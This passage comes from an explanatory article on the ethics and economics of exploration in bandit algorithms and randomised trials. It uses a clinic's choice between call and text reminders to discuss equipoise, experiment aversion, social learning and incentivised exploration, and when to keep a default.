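| Su and colleagues, videos | Many videos, few views of new ones | Exploration, since both groups used the same ranking system |
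| De Moor and colleagues, simulated bank | Varied from fully random to almost all ordinary decisions | Random data, which made accurate prediction possible |

Exploration contributed least at Yahoo and in the hiring study, where the organisation already had enough varied data to get most of the gain straight away from a better model. The clinic can't count on a similar gain from a better model, since its log contains no calls. The simulated bank is the more relevant comparison for the clinic, although it is also the least realistic.

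These studies may give too favourable a picture. Employees of the companies involved wrote the Microsoft and Yahoo papers and the video study, and a company that tries something new and loses money has little reason to write about it. Yahoo published clicks only relative to random choice, to protect business information. None of the studies measures how many similar trials failed or went unreported, so the size of this bias is unknown. Failures are sometimes published, as with the earlier MRI study, in which calls made practically no difference.

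The Underground strike is useful here because it pushed thousands of people onto whatever other route they could find, whether or not it looked promising. The study counted everyone, including the large majority who gained nothing lasting. Roughly one in 20 or 30 found a route they preferred to their usual one. Reminders differ from train routes, but a similar chance of success would be just about enough to justify the clinic's earlier trial of 100 calls, which needs a chance of only about 3%.

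## Who bears the cost of exploration, and when should it not be done?

A trial of 100 calls can be worthwhile for the clinic even if, on average, it leaves the 100 patients who get them worse off. In the earlier example with four patients left and a uniform prior, starting with a call lowers the first patient's chance of attending by ten percentage points but adds 0.133 expected attendances among the other three, for a net gain of 0.033. Slivkins and colleagues note that people may consider this burden unfair because the benefits go mainly to future users.

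### Equipoise

The objection to exploration is most serious in medicine, where a worse treatment can kill a patient. Bastani and colleagues write that it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the treatment that currently looks best for that patient, which would rule out deliberate exploration. *The ethics of clinical trials* raises particular concern about new treatments that prove worse than the standard one, because patients could have had the standard treatment outside the trial.

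A trial is usually considered acceptable in a state of *equipoise*, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better, because doctors are then not knowingly giving either group the worse one. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* distinguishes *theoretical equipoise*, the uncertainty of an individual investigator, from *clinical equipoise*, which includes honest disagreement among experts. According to *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, clinical equipoise also implies that every patient must get competent care and that taking part must not systematically disadvantage anyone.

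A manager who expects 50% attendance after a call and 60% after a text is not in theoretical equipoise. But predictions based on other clinics' results ranged from 60% to 76% for calls, so well-informed people could disagree with the manager, and clinical equipoise could still hold.

It is less clear whether equipoise survives once a bandit algorithm starts to favour one action. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, a single missed appointment lowered the probability of a call from 0.40 to 0.16. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* quotes Scott Saxman's view that the first results disturb equipoise. On that view, the clinic must immediately shift patients towards the action that is doing better. But if the clinic really believes that calls are worse, shifting patients is not enough, because it is still knowingly giving the worse reminder to about one patient in six, and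 it should stop the trial.

*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* points out that this argument depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the probabilities express a single agent's beliefs. Thompson sampling satisfies this formally, but its probabilities come from a prior that the clinic may have chosen for convenience. They may therefore differ from the beliefs of an expert, who would hardly change their mind over a single missed appointment.

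The other assumption is that equipoise requires equal odds. *Rejoinder*, a reply to a critic who called response-adaptive trials "explicitly unethical", rejects this. If 40% of experts favour a treatment and may ethically give it to all their own patients, it can't be unethical to give it to trial patients with some probability.

That reply works well early in a trial but less well later. If only 50 of the first 100 patients called attend, few experts would still recommend calls at this clinic. If the clinic keeps calling 2% of patients to get usable estimates, it needs another justification, such as the patients' consent.

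Patients can give meaningful consent only if they know whom the trial is meant to benefit. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* argues that benefits to future patients have to justify the risks, and that the consent process must make this clear. However, such openness may discourage people from taking part. In *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research*, patients were less willing to join a study when its description expressed equipoise.

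A patient's risk also depends on when they arrive. With UCB, the earliest patients get nearly all the calls if calls turn out to be worse. Giving everyone in the trial the same chance of a call would spread the risk more evenly.

### The A/B effect

Some people object to an experiment that compares two policies even when they would accept either policy on its own. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, call this the "A/B effect" and studied it in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director prints it on every doctor's badge, others that the director puts up posters, and others that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the appropriateness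 of the badges at 3.93 on average, the posters at 4.35 and the experiment at 2.74.

The effect also appeared in six of seven non-medical scenarios and among health professionals. In four experiments where the researchers analysed people's reasons, none of the descriptions mentioned consent. Yet 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy.

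Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that randomly assigns people one or the other is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The figures from Meyer and colleagues fit this pattern in the non-medical scenarios. For retirement savings plans, 19% objected to each policy and 37% to the experiment.

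The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy that each person likes least. Each participant had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people, using new data to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. In the seven non-medical scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the least-liked policies, so the aversion disappeared. They criticised the design of the hospital checklist scenario and one about blood-pressure drugs, but did not reanalyse either. For example, only the description of the checklist experiment reveals that the director is withholding a second measure that might save lives.

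Heck, Chabris and colleagues then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020).

| Scenario | Average rating of each person's least-liked policy | Average rating of the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked the experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
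| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, the experiment did worse than the least-liked policy. This answers the statistical criticism but not the criticism of the scenarios' wording. Participants were also divided. In the drug scenario, most ranked the experiment best, yet its average rating was the lowest.

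Attempts to replicate experiment aversion have had mixed results. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, describes seven replications with 5,200 participants. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the effect appeared only in the one that copied an original study exactly. The other six used different wording, countries and recruitment platforms. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that these six changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered.

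Vogt, Heck and colleagues later surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below their least-liked option, while 6% to 35% rated it above their favourite. Aversion was lowest for trials of Covid-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could assume experts already knew the answer.

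People may also disapprove of an experiment and still choose it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps low-income households replace old fridges. Participants chose between a letter, a reminder placed inside the fridge, and a randomised comparison of the two. Only 39% called the comparison the most morally appropriate option, but 61% said they would choose it. When the decision could affect 200 real households, 72% chose it, as did 67% of 75 policy experts. These last two groups could earn money by predicting the results, which gave them an extra reason to want the information.

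*Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2024) found similar support in a representative survey of 2,114 Dutch voters. A majority approved of experimentation for five of six policies. The evidence as a whole suggests that a clinic should expect a sizeable minority of patients, but not most, to object to a trial.

Keeping an untested default is also a choice made without evidence. Meyer and colleagues give the example of Pearson Education, whose software originally showed students no encouraging messages. The company drew criticism for randomly assigning schools to versions with and without them. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had feared the criticism and followed its instincts instead, it might have given every student the worse version.

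The clinic's default is slightly more tested than the policies in these surveys, because 10,000 texts would probably have revealed any common, serious harm. But if calls would work better, texting everybody also leads to missed appointments that calls would have prevented. Nobody complains about this because nobody can identify the patients who would have come after a call.

### Leaving exploration to individuals

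Instead of assigning calls, the clinic could let patients choose their own reminder and show them how earlier patients fared. Patients with a single appointment would pick whichever reminder looks better, as the greedy algorithm does. Patients with several appointments have more reason to experiment, because they can use what they learn. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether this incentive leads to enough exploration.

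In their model, each person makes m decisions in a row, called an *episode*, and then leaves. At each decision, the person can take one of two actions, each with a reward of 0 or 1, or skip the turn. Taking an action has a small cost. Everyone starts from the same Beta priors, sees all earlier outcomes and chooses the best plan for their own episode. They may care about their total reward, their best result or their worst one.

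Suppose every clinic patient has four appointments and a uniform prior for calls, and we ignore the small cost. The first patient gains 0.033 expected attendances by starting with a call, so this patient tries one. If the patient misses that appointment, the estimate for calls falls to 1/3, and neither this patient nor any later one has enough appointments left to justify another call. The same happens if the patient attends after the first call and misses after the second, because the estimate is then 1/2 under a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which justifies a call only with at least seven appointments to come. If calls really bring in 70%, patients therefore give up within two calls with probability

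0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51.

A clinic planning for 10,000 appointments with the same prior would continue in both cases.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that such failures have a positive probability for any fixed m, provided that one action looks better at first and the cost of each try is small enough. Averaged over the priors, regret after T episodes is at least

c₀ · (T − N₀),

where c₀ is positive and neither constant depends on T. Regret therefore grows linearly. In the proof, the better action starts with a run of failures so bad that even m − 1 successes in a row would leave it looking worse than the other. Nobody then has a reason to try it again.

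The guaranteed probability of failure shrinks exponentially as m grows, so we learn little from the theorem about people who make hundreds of decisions. The theorem also depends on everyone seeing the full history and on the small cost. If there were no cost and no option to skip, people who care only about their best result would have nothing to lose after one success. If they then chose at random, they would explore enough for later people to find the better action.

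An organisation can also encourage exploration by controlling what people know. Kremer, Mansour and Perry proposed this in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014), an early paper on *incentivised exploration*. In their model, a planner sees all earlier outcomes, while each new person sees only a recommendation.

The clinic could apply the idea to its log. Suppose patients can't see the log and think that attendance after a text is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. They expect 45% after a call, so without advice they would all choose a text. The clinic announces that it will recommend calls to everyone if its log shows 40%, and to a randomly chosen share s of patients if its log shows 60%. A patient who gets a recommendation to call doesn't know which case applies. Following it is worthwhile if

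½ · (0.45 − 0.40) + ½ · s · (0.45 − 0.60) ≥ 0,

which is true for any s up to 1/3. The log shows 60%, so the clinic can persuade up to a third of its patients to try a call.

This solves the problem of motivation but not fairness. If the clinic also expects 45% after a call, it knows each patient who follows the recommendation gives up 15 percentage points. The scheme works only because patients don't know this, which is hard to reconcile with informed consent. The clinic could instead openly pay patients to try a call.

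### When to keep the default

Even with willing patients, a trial makes little sense when few decisions remain, because hardly anyone can benefit from the result. A clinic about to replace its booking system could rely on results from other clinics instead. If several small clinics face the same choice, one could run a trial for all of them, so that the result can inform more decisions.

Irreversible or severe harm is a stronger reason to keep the default. Going back to texts or capping total losses doesn't help a patient whom a call has already put in danger. In the earlier example, one call in 5,000 revealed a secret appointment to a violent partner. The clinic would need about 15,000 calls without an incident to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 5,000. It would do better to study incident reports from clinics that already call, rehearse calls with staff, and ask patients in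 advance how it may contact them.

Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. If the clinic wants to know whether calls reduce hospital admissions over five years, but will replace its booking system in three, the answer will come after its last decision. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that many medical trials need much longer follow-up than website tests, although hospitals can measure some important outcomes quickly, such as length of stay. The clinic could use long-term records from places that already call patients. It could also run a short trial that measures attendance, but only if other evidence links attendance to fewer admissions.

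Finally, a comparison can mislead when the action taken for one patient affects another. Dur and colleagues list independent outcomes among the conditions for an unbiased trial. Suppose 600 of a clinic's 1,000 patients would attend if it texted everybody. The clinic instead calls 500 and texts 500, and the calls keep its phone lines so busy that texted patients can't get through to rebook. Attendance is 65% after a call and 55% after a text, so calls appear ten percentage points better, even though the total is still 600. A group of clinics could avoid this by assigning whole clinics to calls or texts. Before making any calls, a single clinic could use its phone records to simulate how busy the lines would be.
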